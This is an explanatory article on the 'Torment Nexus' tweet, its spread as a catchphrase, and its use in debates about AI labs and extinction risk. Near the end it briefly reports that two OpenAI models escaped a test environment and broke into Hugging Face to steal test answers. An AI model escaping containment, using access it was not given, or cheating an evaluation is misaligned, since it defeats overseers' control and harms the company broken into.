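# Alex Blechman's "Torment Nexus" tweet and its use in arguments about AI risk

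## The tweet, its author and how it spread

The Torment Nexus is an imaginary invention from a two-line joke that the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted on Twitter (now X) on 8 November 2021. The name became shorthand for a harmful technology that a company builds after a story warned against it. Critics first used it against technology companies in general, and later against those building artificial intelligence.

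Blechman's joke has two speakers. A "Sci-Fi Author" says, "In my book I invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale." A "Tech Company" then announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus from classic sci-fi novel ..."

The joke depends on the fictional novel's title, *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*, which states the book's warning as an order. Readers of a real novel usually have to work out the warning from the plot, who suffers and what the writer seems to think of it, and careful readers can disagree. Blechman's tech company can't name the book without repeating the order it has just broken, yet it names it proudly, calling it a "classic". "At long last" suggests years of effort towards something the staff had always wanted. They can't claim they weren't warned, because they know and admire the novel, but they have taken only the machine from it.

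Blechman never says what the machine does. We know from "Torment" that it hurts people, but "Nexus" is the kind of grand, vague noun that a marketing department might pick. Readers can therefore apply the joke to whatever product is in the news, which probably helped it spread.

In the joke, the fictional author says the book was a warning, the machine is clearly harmful from its name, and the company boasts that it took the idea from the book. Anyone who calls a real product a Torment Nexus is making all three claims, usually without arguing for them. With a real novel and a real company, any of them can be false.

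The fictional author in the tweet "invented" the Torment Nexus, so there was nothing to warn anyone about before the book, and the company got the idea from the person who wanted to prevent it. Blechman treats this as part of the joke, but science fiction writers, including Charles Stross, later seriously accepted a share of the blame.

### Facebook becomes Meta

On 28 October 2021, eleven days before the tweet, Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook's parent company Meta. The new name was short for "metaverse", a shared virtual world that people enter through headsets or screens. Zuckerberg said the metaverse would now come first for the company, ahead of Facebook.

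Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in his 1992 bestseller *Snow Crash*, as the writer Matthew Ball notes in *Interviewing Epic Games Founder/CEO Tim Sweeney and Author/Entrepreneur Neal Stephenson*. The novel is an unlikely source for a company's name, because in it the United States has broken up into territories run by private businesses, and a virus in the virtual world damages the brains of programmers who look at it.

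Zuckerberg's presentation of the idea is also relevant because the second line of the joke parodies a product announcement. In *Regressive Futuring*, Grybos (2026) studied the 77-minute keynote video in which Zuckerberg introduced the new name. The video showed mock-ups of people playing games, exercising, working and shopping in the metaverse, and ended with a short recorded message that Grybos describes as a "love letter to technology".

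By then, public opinion outside the industry had turned broadly against large technology companies. Grybos traces this "techlash" through the 2010s to a peak around 2018. For Facebook, the low points included meddling in the 2016 US presidential election, the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the use of its platform in human rights violations in Myanmar. Grybos reads the keynote as a conservative defence against this criticism, in which Zuckerberg offered some self-directed humour and a few passing references to governance, then returned to the familiar story of the visionary founder and the better world to come. This is one critic's interpretation, but it explains why a line as cheerful as "At long last" would have been funny in that fortnight.

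The renaming probably prompted the tweet. Know Your Meme's *What Is 'Torment Nexus?'* (2022), an explainer from a website that documents internet jokes, calls the tweet "likely a reference" to Meta's plans. The link is inferred from the timing and the obvious fit between the two events, as there is no sourced confirmation from Blechman.

The tweet also matches Meta and Stephenson's *Snow Crash* less closely than it seems to. The company in the tweet has finished its machine, whereas Meta in November 2021 had a name, a plan and a video. Stephenson's title contains no warning like the one in the tweet's fictional novel, *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stephenson also belongs to both sides of the joke, author and tech company, since Ball introduces him as a co-founder of the blockchain start-up Lamina1 and the AI storytelling platform Whenere.

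Blechman was not alone in this complaint. At about the same time, probably on 10 November, the Twitter user axbom, who teaches an ethics course, recommended a radio segment on the metaverse's origins in science fiction, saying it exposed the failure of tech moguls to "even understand the basic premise of the science fiction they claim to adore". In a follow-up, axbom pointed to the historian Jill Lepore's argument that the young Elon Musk was excited by futures that mid-century writers had meant as warnings. The criticism was already circulating that week at the length of a radio programme or an essay, and Blechman reduced it to two lines and gave it a name.

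The tweet does not mention artificial intelligence. Blechman posted it just over a year before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Grybos notes that the hype cycle had moved on to generative AI by the time commentators were pronouncing the metaverse dead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are AI labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. They are a natural target for the joke because some of their leaders talk openly about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that he had concentrated on risks over benefits and wanted to avoid "sci-fi baggage". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines this passage in a critique of how such companies claim authority over the future.

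### Alex Blechman

The journalist Mathew Ingram, who named a newsletter after the Torment Nexus, describes Blechman as "a writer for The Onion", the American publication that prints invented news stories in the style of serious newspaper reporting. That training shows in the tweet, where the company's line is a plausible corporate announcement except for one impossible book title.

Two databases list a longer career under the name Alexander Blechman. IMDb's *Alexander Blechman* lists television and web work, starting with an episode of an Onion series in 2010 and 20 episodes of *The Onion News Network*, a parody of cable news, in 2011. It also lists *The Onion's Extremely Accurate History of the Internet* (2012), the series *Tough Season* (2013) and an episode of *Breaking News* (2019). MobyGames' *Alexander Blechman* adds six video games: five browser games from 2015 to 2018 and *Starship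 Troopers: Terran Command* (2022).

Neither database mentions the Twitter account, but the Alexander Blechman they list is almost certainly the tweet's author. Both pages connect him to The Onion's company and credit him on *Terran Command*, so they describe the same person. If someone else wrote the tweet, The Onion would have had to employ two comedy writers with practically the same name. The games also suggest a link. In January 2020 an Alex Blechman made *You Are the Rats in the Walls*, which is named after an H. P. Lovecraft horror story and addresses the player as "you" in its title, as the older browser games do. *It's Very Wrong to Do Cannibalism* (2020), a Lovecraft column on Tor.com, discusses playing the game.

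Those older games look like the work of ClickHole, The Onion's sister site, which made fun of clickbait. MobyGames lists the company only as Onion Inc., but the titles are fairly strong evidence. ClickHole published comic text games called ClickVentures, in which the reader picks what happens next. *You Are an Online Clickbait Satirist*, an article in the interactive fiction magazine SPAG, complains that the weaker ones all follow the pattern "You're an X, Can You Y?" One of Blechman's credits from 2017 is *You Are Lin-Manuel Miranda! Can You Avoid Blowing All Your "Hamilton" Money at the Mall?* The article also reports that ClickHole's own staff wrote all the ClickVentures, one author to each, which is consistent with Blechman having been a writer on Onion Inc.'s payroll.

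His last browser game on the MobyGames list, from 2018, is set in *Westworld*, the film and later television series about a theme park whose lifelike robots turn on the paying guests. To judge by its full title, the player is a guest who has come back to look for a wedding ring lost with one of the robots. So three years before the Torment Nexus tweet, Blechman was already making comedy out of a famous warning about a company's technology, and out of a customer preoccupied with something else.

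IMDb also credits Blechman with the story of *Terran Command*, a strategy game set in the world of the *Starship Troopers* films. Its publisher, Slitherine (2022), announced the release on 16 June 2022, seven months after the tweet. Paul Verhoeven's 1997 film, the first in the series, is a satire in which handsome young soldiers serve a militarist state without ever noticing what it is. The game puts the player in command of those soldiers. Blechman did nothing wrong by working on a commercial game based on a satire, since a game hurts nobody and a writer can carry the satire over into the new version. But his credit is a reminder of how ordinary it is for a critical story to be turned into merchandise.

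Blechman is not known to have discussed the tweet, its fame or artificial intelligence in any interview, podcast or later post, so the opinions about AI that people now express with his phrase can't be assumed to be his.

### From a tweet to a catchphrase

The tweet was popular on Twitter and then elsewhere. It received over 35,000 retweets and 120,800 likes in seven months, according to *Torment Nexus*, Know Your Meme's main entry on the phrase.

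The joke then spread to Reddit, a site made up of topic forums where users vote posts up or down. On 22 November 2021 a user reposted it to r/ABoringDystopia, where it gained over 15,800 upvotes in seven months. In the heading, "They thought it was an instruction manual", the user spelled out the mistake that Blechman had left readers to infer. A second repost, to r/Cyberpunk on 22 January 2022, gained over 10,300 upvotes in five months. Cyberpunk is the branch of science fiction to which *Snow Crash* belongs.

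The following month, people began using the joke to reply to news stories. MoviePass, a subscription service for cinema tickets, planned to show its customers adverts and track their eyes through a camera to make sure they were watching. Viewers of the British series *Black Mirror* recognised the idea from the episode "Fifteen Million Merits", in which people who look away from an advert hear a piercing noise until they look back. On 13 February 2022 a Twitter user answered the MoviePass news with a screenshot of Blechman's tweet. The reply had a modest reach, with over 360 retweets and 4,000 likes in four months. The case closely matches the joke, since the fictional device and the planned one both checked that people were watching adverts, for the same commercial reason. However, the company in the joke boasts of building something from fiction, while Know Your Meme reports only a similarity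 between MoviePass's plan and the episode, and no sign that the company took the idea from it.

The phrase reached a far larger audience on 14 June 2022, when Netflix announced a reality contest based on its own drama *Squid Game*, in which people in desperate debt play children's games for a cash prize and the losers die. Know Your Meme describes the drama as a commentary on capitalism and human exploitation. Several people responded to the announcement by mentioning the Torment Nexus, and one of their tweets gained 10,400 retweets and 60,000 likes in less than 24 hours, about half the likes that Blechman's original had collected in seven months.

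People applied the phrase to *Squid Game* even though the case differed from the tweet in several ways. Netflix was proposing a television contest, not a new technology, and nobody would die in it. The tweet also has an author give the warning and a tech company ignore it, whereas Netflix had both released the drama and proposed the contest. People seem to have been responding to a company missing the point of a story, whether or not it had built anything dangerous.

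By the end of June 2022, people could use the name "Torment Nexus" without the rest of the joke. In February, the person who replied to MoviePass had needed a screenshot to make the point. On 29 June, the Know Your Meme explainer gave example sentences such as "Major Torment Nexus vibes", which leaves out the joke's science fiction author, tech company and novel.

Later writers could assume that their readers knew the tweet. On 28 July 2023, Jim Ray published a short story as a thread on the social network Mastodon. MetaFilter's *I found it interesting and rewarding* (2023) brought it to a wider readership that September. In Ray's story, the Torment Nexus has launched, an arch-demon has begun a promised 10,000 years of suffering, and the narrator feels that this is a good moment to share a few reflections on working at the company. Blechman's tweet had the company speak as a whole, but Ray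 added employees and satirized them in the thread's 17 further posts. Ingram thinks that the joke "sums up so much about where we are right now" with technology, but still reprints the original tweet for subscribers who don't recognize the reference in the newsletter's name.

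## What the phrase means and how critics of AI use it

Blechman never defined the Torment Nexus, so its definitions come mostly from journalists explaining the joke in articles about other subjects. Katie Wickens gave an early one in PC Gamer's *Modern tech is treading some serious Torment Nexus territory*, published in January 2023 after the consumer electronics fair CES. She described a "growing concern that science fiction will continue to become science fact", as money-hungry companies turn old fears into products. In August 2025, Dais Johnston defined the phrase more briefly in Inverse's *Mr. Beast Is Threatening To Make A Hunger Games-Inspired Reality Show* as "shorthand for something that backfired in fiction being unironically replicated in reality". A month later, Gabriel Burrow, an editor of the *MOSF Journal of Science Fiction*, wrote that the joke is about how "tech executives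 fail to engage with the critical aspect of science fiction", even when it is obvious.

All three writers use the phrase in its strict sense, to mean a real attempt to build a fictional invention that came with a warning. They differ over what the builder has done wrong. By Wickens's definition, a company could produce a Torment Nexus even if nobody there had read the fiction, as long as it sells what people had learned to fear. Johnston's word "replicated" suggests copying, and Burrow blames only how executives read. MoviePass's plan to check that customers were watching adverts would therefore count for Wickens but probably not for Burrow, since nobody has shown that the company took the idea from *Black Mirror*.

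Used loosely, "Torment Nexus" means any technology the speaker finds sinister, whether or not it appeared in fiction first. *I was Promised a Cool Cyberpunk Dystopia*, an article in the student magazine *UTS Vertigo*, explains the phrase as "commercialised dystopian technology", which leaves out the novel in Blechman's tweet.

Even writers who define the phrase strictly go on to use it loosely. Johnston's list of examples, which ends with "Everything Elon Musk does", includes the novelist George R. R. Martin's part in an experiment to clone direwolves. The direwolves in Martin's books are mostly loyal protectors of the children who raise them, so it is hard to see what backfired. Another example is Palantir, the data company that Peter Thiel named after a seeing stone in *The Lord of the Rings*. The stone corrupts a wizard, but Thiel borrowed only its name.

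Wickens matches gadgets from the fair, and a few older products, with lines from science fiction, some much more closely than others. The AI service re;memory offers conversations with an imitation of a dead relative, which is very nearly the plot of the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back". A casino in the metaverse is paired with a line from *Snow Crash* about why nobody can sell drugs there, which has little to do with gambling. Wickens says that much of the article is in jest, so it would be silly to grade the comparisons. But readers can check a use of the phrase only if it follows the strict sense. Someone who doubts the re;memory comparison can watch the episode, whereas "everything Elon Musk does" only expresses Johnston's opinion of Musk.

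### Ernest Cline's metaverse

On 4 January 2024, news broke that the novelist Ernest Cline was helping to launch a metaverse inspired by his bestseller *Ready Player One*. In the novel, people in a collapsing United States of 2045 escape their lives in a virtual world called the OASIS. Cline's partners were Dan Farah, a producer of the film version, and the technology company Futureverse. Their new firm, Readyverse Studios, had about 30 employees and an arrangement with Warner Bros. Discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Ready Player One’ IRL?* (2024).

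Gizmodo's *The Author of Ready Player One Has Launched His Own Torment Nexus* called Ernest Cline's launch "a perfect example". The article uses a very strict definition, in which futurists write books about the dangers of an idea and entrepreneurs then misread the books and try to build it. The only difference it noted was that Cline had done this without a tech billionaire.

The OASIS is a fictional invention, and Cline was trying to build something like it, but it is less clear that his book was a warning. Gizmodo wrote that the book "arguably warned us" about getting lost in the metaverse, though the line under the headline drops the "arguably". PC Gamer's *Here comes the Torment Nexus* expressed the same doubt ("Maybe this isn't exactly that") but found a cautionary note in the ending, where the hero, Wade Watts, wins control of the OASIS and shuts it on Tuesdays and Thursdays so that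 people will go outside. That detail is from Steven Spielberg's film, which Cline co-wrote. The novel ends in a similar mood, with Wade noticing that for once he doesn't want to log back in.

Neither ending amounts to "Don't Create the OASIS". In the film, Wade leaves it running five days a week. For most of the story, he fights to keep it from a murderous corporation, Innovative Online Industries. Cline seems much more worried about who owns the virtual world than about whether it exists.

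Cline's comments to the Los Angeles Times fit this. He wanted people to go on adventures with characters they could previously revisit only by watching a film again. He also looked forward to the sale of virtual helicopters, super yachts and a Lamborghini, because such goods offer wish fulfilment, which the newspaper calls a theme of the book. These comments suggest that he always liked the virtual world he wrote about. The joke is about a company that misunderstands an author, so it probably doesn't apply here, since Cline is unlikely to have misunderstood his own book.

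A better criticism is that the Readyverse looked like something the novel's villains might run. Futureverse's co-founder Shara Senderoff talked about charging users a few dollars at a time for things like new outfits, but the OASIS in the novel sells virtual goods too, so even this is not decisive. When Readyverse announced a game called *Open* that March, Gizmodo Australia repeated the charge more gently. It said one would have presumed the book was a cautionary tale, but allowed that "maybe we could all use a little diversion now and then".

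### Sam Altman and *Her*

A more famous case for critics of AI is Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*. Theodore, a lonely man going through a divorce, falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. He learns that she is having similar romances with hundreds of other users, and eventually she and the other systems leave for some higher plane.

In September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named *Her* as his favourite film depiction of AI. He called it "incredibly prophetic" about people using AI through conversation and said it had "more than a little bit inspired us", according to the Film Stories piece *Her*. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation, and Altman posted "her". Users were already remarking on how much the assistant sounded like Johansson, according to the Daily Dot (2024). Johansson then revealed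 that Altman had asked to use her voice and that she had refused. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice, called Sky.

Altman himself had said that his company took inspiration from the film. That is far better evidence of copying than critics had against MoviePass, but they disagree about whether Jonze meant the film as a warning.

TIME's *OpenAI* reports that some observers called *Her* a dystopia about the hollowness of falling in love with an AI. In a Wired article headlined "I Am Once Again Asking Our Tech Overlords to Watch the Whole Movie", Brian Barrett pointed out that Theodore writes to his ex-wife and watches the sunrise with a neighbour only after Samantha has gone, so the AI had been helping him to put off his own life.

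The technology writer M. G. Siegler, in *GPT-4o & the End of 'Her'*, hated this argument. He objected that films are not documentaries and can't show what a real product will lead to. If he is right, that defeats every Torment Nexus argument, but it fits poorly with his view that science fiction can inspire good products. His other objection is specific to the film, whose ending he reads as Jonze's apology to his former wife, the director Sofia Coppola, with the AI as little more than a way to make it. That may well be true, but the film can also be about technology.

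The best evidence of what *Her* says about technology comes from people who discussed it before OpenAI existed. In a 2013 interview published by GBH, Jonze said there was "not a simple answer" to that question, and that the longing for intimacy and the obstacles to it had probably always existed. He was delighted that some viewers found the film romantic while others found it sad, creepy or hopeful. The reviewer in Film Comment's *Film of the Week* admired it because it "doesn't offer a Terrible Warning". John Bleasdale goes further in The New World, and if he is right, Altman understood the film perfectly well. Bleasdale argues that it persuades us to want Samantha because it is advertising, made by a director who had made commercials for Ikea and Apple.

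In June 2024, Artnet News' *Big Tech Is Using Art as a Dystopian Honeypot* printed Blechman's tweet to explain the affair, while noting that *Her* is "not really dystopian, per se". The article said the film might still teach us that we too easily imagine a human mind behind human-sounding speech. But it said the likelier danger was companies using chatbots to exploit lonely people, which *Her* does not prepare us for. In the film, Samantha breaks Theodore's heart by leaving, whereas a company that charges by the month would presumably want her to stay.

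Altman has a partial defence, since in 2023 he praised the conversational interface in *Her*, which a company can copy without copying the romance. Johansson's account makes this less convincing. She said Altman told her that her voice "would be comforting to people", so he seems to have wanted some of Samantha's warmth as well. Even so, *Her* doesn't clearly meet the strict definition. Anyone who calls GPT-4o a Torment Nexus because of the film is relying on one interpretation of it, and Jonze deliberately left it open to others.

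### The phrase in arguments about AI

In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Wickens's list included AI only as particular consumer products, such as re;memory and a fluffy toy dinosaur that analyses a child's speech and reports to the parents. Later writers applied the phrase to AI companies and to AI as a whole, and often left out the cautionary story.

The historian Jill Lepore keeps to the strict sense of the phrase, with Burrow's emphasis on bad reading. In "What Robots Want", a chapter of *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she cites the tweet as an example of people reading science fiction literally and treating cautionary tales as guidebooks for building technologies that harm humanity. She had reached the idea independently, since axbom was already recommending her argument about Musk's taste in science fiction in the week of the tweet.

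In March 2025 Altman posted a short story about grief by an unreleased OpenAI model and said it was the first AI writing that had really struck him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Thinks This ChatGPT Short Story Is Beautiful* dismissed it as trash. The article compares Altman to "tech bros" who read science fiction and picture themselves creating the "torment nexus" of their dreams. It names no novel that warned against AI fiction, and its complaints are about purple prose and the machine-written submissions that had swamped the magazine *Clarkesworld*. It uses the phrase in the loose sense, keeping only the joke's belief that technology executives are bad readers.

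In *We Just Build Hammers*, Coraline Ada Ehmke (2025) addresses the people who write software and disputes the idea that technology is a neutral tool, like a hammer that a carpenter or a torturer might pick up. Chapter 9 is titled "We're Building the Torment Nexus". Ehmke's "we" attributes the boast to a company's workers rather than to the company, as Blechman's tweet did. An earlier chapter shows why that matters to her by describing a 1972 anniversary event of the ACM, a computing society, where a speaker, Berkeley, challenged colleagues by name to quit their military work and most of the audience walked out.

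Ehmke draws on science fiction throughout, and borrows another chapter title from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. But the book's main harms are advertising technology, surveillance and algorithmic manipulation, which are whole industries rather than inventions from a single novel. The chapter title is therefore closer to the loose sense, although Ehmke takes the fiction more seriously than most people who use the phrase that way.

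The conservative writer Sohrab Ahmari used the phrase in a lecture to a Catholic audience at a conference that Villanova University co-sponsored. Commonweal published the lecture on 30 November 2025 as *Escaping the 'Torment Nexus'*. Ahmari explains the joke and says that it "cuts close to the bone" in political economy, because robotics and AI threaten to widen the gap between a few giant corporations and everyone else. He adds that the same technologies could free people from drudgery and give them back time for worship, care and creativity. He writes that we could end up in the Torment Nexus or in a world of "broadly shared abundance".

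Ahmari has changed the meaning considerably. Blechman's fictional novel warned against creating the Torment Nexus at all, whereas Ahmari's is a kind of society, and whether we get it depends on who holds power over machines that might equally do good. He wants stronger unions, and AI ethics boards where organised labour and the Church meet technologists face to face. His argument does not depend on science fiction. By December, Commonweal's *The Future of Christian Democracy* (2025), a sheet of discussion questions for readers, included a question about whether unions were a strong enough answer to "the AI 'Torment Nexus'", as if the phrase were simply a name for AI's power.

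People who use the phrase don't necessarily dislike technology. When Ingram launched his newsletter *The Torment Nexus*, he told readers that he wasn't "anti-technology, by any means", and that he had enjoyed digital technology since buying an Atari in the mid-1980s. He promised to say so when a technology helped people or when critics had misunderstood its makers. His complaints range from printers that won't work with cheap ink to Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar, and he sees AI as the latest product of a try-it-and-see attitude. He uses the phrase in its loose sense, which includes problems that no novelist warned about, such as the printer ink.

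Ingram compares the tweet to another popular meme, the line from *Jurassic Park* about scientists so preoccupied with whether they could that they never asked whether they should. The accusations differ because the scientists never considered the question, whereas the company in Blechman's tweet went ahead despite the warning in the title of a book it loved. Ingram's "see what happens" attitude is the failing of the *Jurassic Park* scientists.

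People also use the phrase outside arguments about AI. In July 2026 Will Mason-Wilkes of the University of Birmingham used it in a paper on British plans for new kinds of aircraft. He argued that a Torment Nexus arises when people treat science fiction as a template for what engineers can achieve and stop using it to criticise the society they live in. His usage is close to the strict sense of the phrase.

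Critics also use the phrase more seriously, to refer to a possible catastrophe. Artnet's article on *Her* appeared just after a group of OpenAI whistleblowers published an open letter, and it quotes their warning that losing control of AI systems could result in human extinction. Much later, after describing a start-up that sells AI girlfriends, the article ends with the remark that "they're hiring down at the Torment Nexus". The whistleblowers' fear has almost nothing in common with the start-up's sales pitch, but the loose sense of the phrase covers both.

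The British scholar Martin Paul Eve connects the joke directly to AI risk in *Theses on the Metaphors of Digital-Textual History* (2024). He cites it while describing a philosophy common in Silicon Valley that apparently recognises the danger of AI overreach, even as the companies there pursue the "apocalyptic endgame" they say they want to avoid. In Eve's version, the warning comes from the builders themselves rather than from a novelist. He attributes their conduct to a belief that knowledge can't be held back. On this view, even the nuclear bomb was inevitable, because it is always wrong not to seek to know more.

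## Whether the joke describes AI labs fairly

A critic who likens an AI lab to the company in Blechman's tweet is arguing that the people at the lab knew about a warning, missed or ignored its point, and are now building the thing it was about, so they are behaving foolishly or wrongly. People who use "Torment Nexus" loosely skip most of this argument. The first part of the strict version fits AI labs, which had a clear warning and knew about it, but it is much harder to show that they missed the point.

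### The warning and who heard it

The best-known warning about AI comes from an essayist rather than a novelist. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for more than two decades that powerful AI could, and probably will, kill everyone, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* recounts how Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and then decided that by default it would wipe us out. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely resembles *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*, but by then the labs had been at work for years and their founders knew the argument from earlier versions.

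Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), began to take superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In a 2015 blog post that NonZero Newsletter discusses, Altman worried that a superintelligence might discard the human species, but he also listed as a benefit that we might upload ourselves and live forever in computers. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

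In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a computer system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as a person. According to the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*.

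The part about DeepMind is true. According to Konstantinou, Legg and Hassabis spoke at a conference Yudkowsky organised in 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's townhouse. Thiel put in $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major investor. So the builders got some of their interest and money through the man who was warning them, much as Blechman's tech company got its idea from the novelist. Although Yudkowsky didn't invent AI, he persuaded people that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, and some of them wanted to build it.

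Altman's remark doesn't establish much more than that. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AGI is one man's opinion of a critic who wanted to halt his company's work, and nobody can check how the 2010s would have gone without Yudkowsky. It also doesn't show whether Yudkowsky is right, since people can be right about a danger and still make it worse. If one essayist could speed up AGI that much, its timing depended on what particular people chose to do, which is awkward for Altman.

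### Building it because of the warning

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI launched. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not". He thought that since it would happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

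When OpenAI's founders announced the lab that December, they wrote that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly, and presented the lab as a way to get a good outcome. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

OpenAI's founders were also worried about who would own the technology. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and they feared that its lead would grow into a monopoly, according to Fortune (2023). By 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, were worried about Musk too. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which they told him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Like Cline with the OASIS,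 they seem to have worried more about who would control AGI than about whether it should exist.

The joke stops fitting here because Altman and Amodei understood the warning and made it part of the case for starting their companies, whereas the company in the tweet doesn't notice it. Martin Paul Eve's description of firms that recognise the danger and pursue it anyway is much closer, though Altman's email shows none of the zeal for knowledge that Eve blames. Altman told Musk that nobody could prevent AI, not that humanity ought to have it.

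Altman's reasoning differs from that of Blechman's tech company, and it may be worse. Someone could explain the novel to a company that had misread it, but people who understand the warning and carry on are taking a risk on everyone else's behalf. Jacob Coxon made this accusation when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI do what people intend. He put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

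It is less certain that the labs are building the thing in the warning. Blechman's machine is harmful by name, whereas the labs say they want AI that people can control. Even Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence might be possible one day. But the labs don't yet fully control what they build, and there has been a small case of what the warnings describe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

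The step from there to extinction is harder to defend. Konstantinou objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI that seeks some power will seek as much as it can get, and points out that a person who wants to cross the street doesn't therefore want to conquer the city. Still, Konstantinou thinks dismissing them would be a mistake.

### Whether someone else would build it anyway

The labs' main defence is the inevitability claim. In its strongest form, it says that if one lab stopped, the others would carry on with little delay, which could be true even if AGI isn't certain. Each lab could then decide only whether to be among the leaders. Staying lets its staff test safety methods on the most capable models and speak to governments with an authority that outsiders lack. They would lose both opportunities if they left, and would prevent very little.

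Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab or country that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so each has a reason to keep going. American labs also fear losing their lead to China, where companies offering models that anyone can download are catching up.

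This claim describes 2026 well, but it was less accurate in 2015. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told Bloomberg it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. He has also said that founding OpenAI was "kind of coin flippy" and very nearly didn't happen, according to Barchart's *We Got Very Close to Not Starting OpenAI*. He remembers that DeepMind already seemed impossibly far ahead, so somebody was trying, but one leading lab with no close rival is not much of a race. The claim became more accurate as people acted on it. By founding a rival, Altman and his colleagues gave the next founders a better reason to start another, and some of their own employees then left to start Anthropic.

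Altman also seems to have thought that OpenAI could influence how many rivals it had. In an October 2022 email to the board, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that one advantage of a company decision was that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

Even if AGI is inevitable, its timing matters. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi quotes a commentator named Nick, who used to think that slowing down was as pointless as slightly delaying a roller coaster. Nick changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers, and now thinks that an extra six months "might decide how this goes". A lab that can't prevent AGI may still be bringing it closer, and it can't excuse that by saying AGI is inevitable.

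### Newport's two options

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the labs' defence outright. In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), a summary of his New York Times article against what he calls "doom trolling", he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car makers exist. He argues that if the labs believe their warnings, they must stop immediately and put all their resources into stopping the other labs, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

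Newport is right that careless rivals wouldn't excuse Ford. But Ford could protect its customers from its trucks by withdrawing them, whereas if Anthropic closed, its customers would still face the same danger from everyone else's AI. Newport also treats belief as all or nothing. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Many people would refuse to build anything at those odds, but someone could honestly think that a careful lab lowers them by continuing to build AI. One reader added that Newport had left out money, and compared the labs to fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew the risks of their business and carried on. That comparison suggests how people can believe a warning and keep working, though it hardly excuses them.

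On 28 July 2026 lab employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that fits neither of Newport's options. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026), including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

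The signatories believe that the danger is serious, that no lab can remove it by stopping alone, and that governments should make it possible for everyone to slow down together. This position is coherent. Newport had probably already seen a version of it, because Anthropic called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios, apparently in the same report that provoked his article.

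He could fairly reply that signing a letter requires little of the signatories, who are still building AI. By one rough count that Zvi reproduces, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's. Soares thought the letter's wording was too soft, and noted that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, it would be closed immediately. Konstantinou adds that the heads of AI companies have called for regulation, but many have resisted actual bills, such as California's SB 1047.

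It would be more convincing if a lab gave something up. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, so a lab can stop alone, at least briefly and after an alarming incident. The labs also have policies for slowing down when their models become dangerous. *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) compares these policies to emergency brakes, though each lab polices itself. Several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached the level at which OpenAI had promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan reported it in July.

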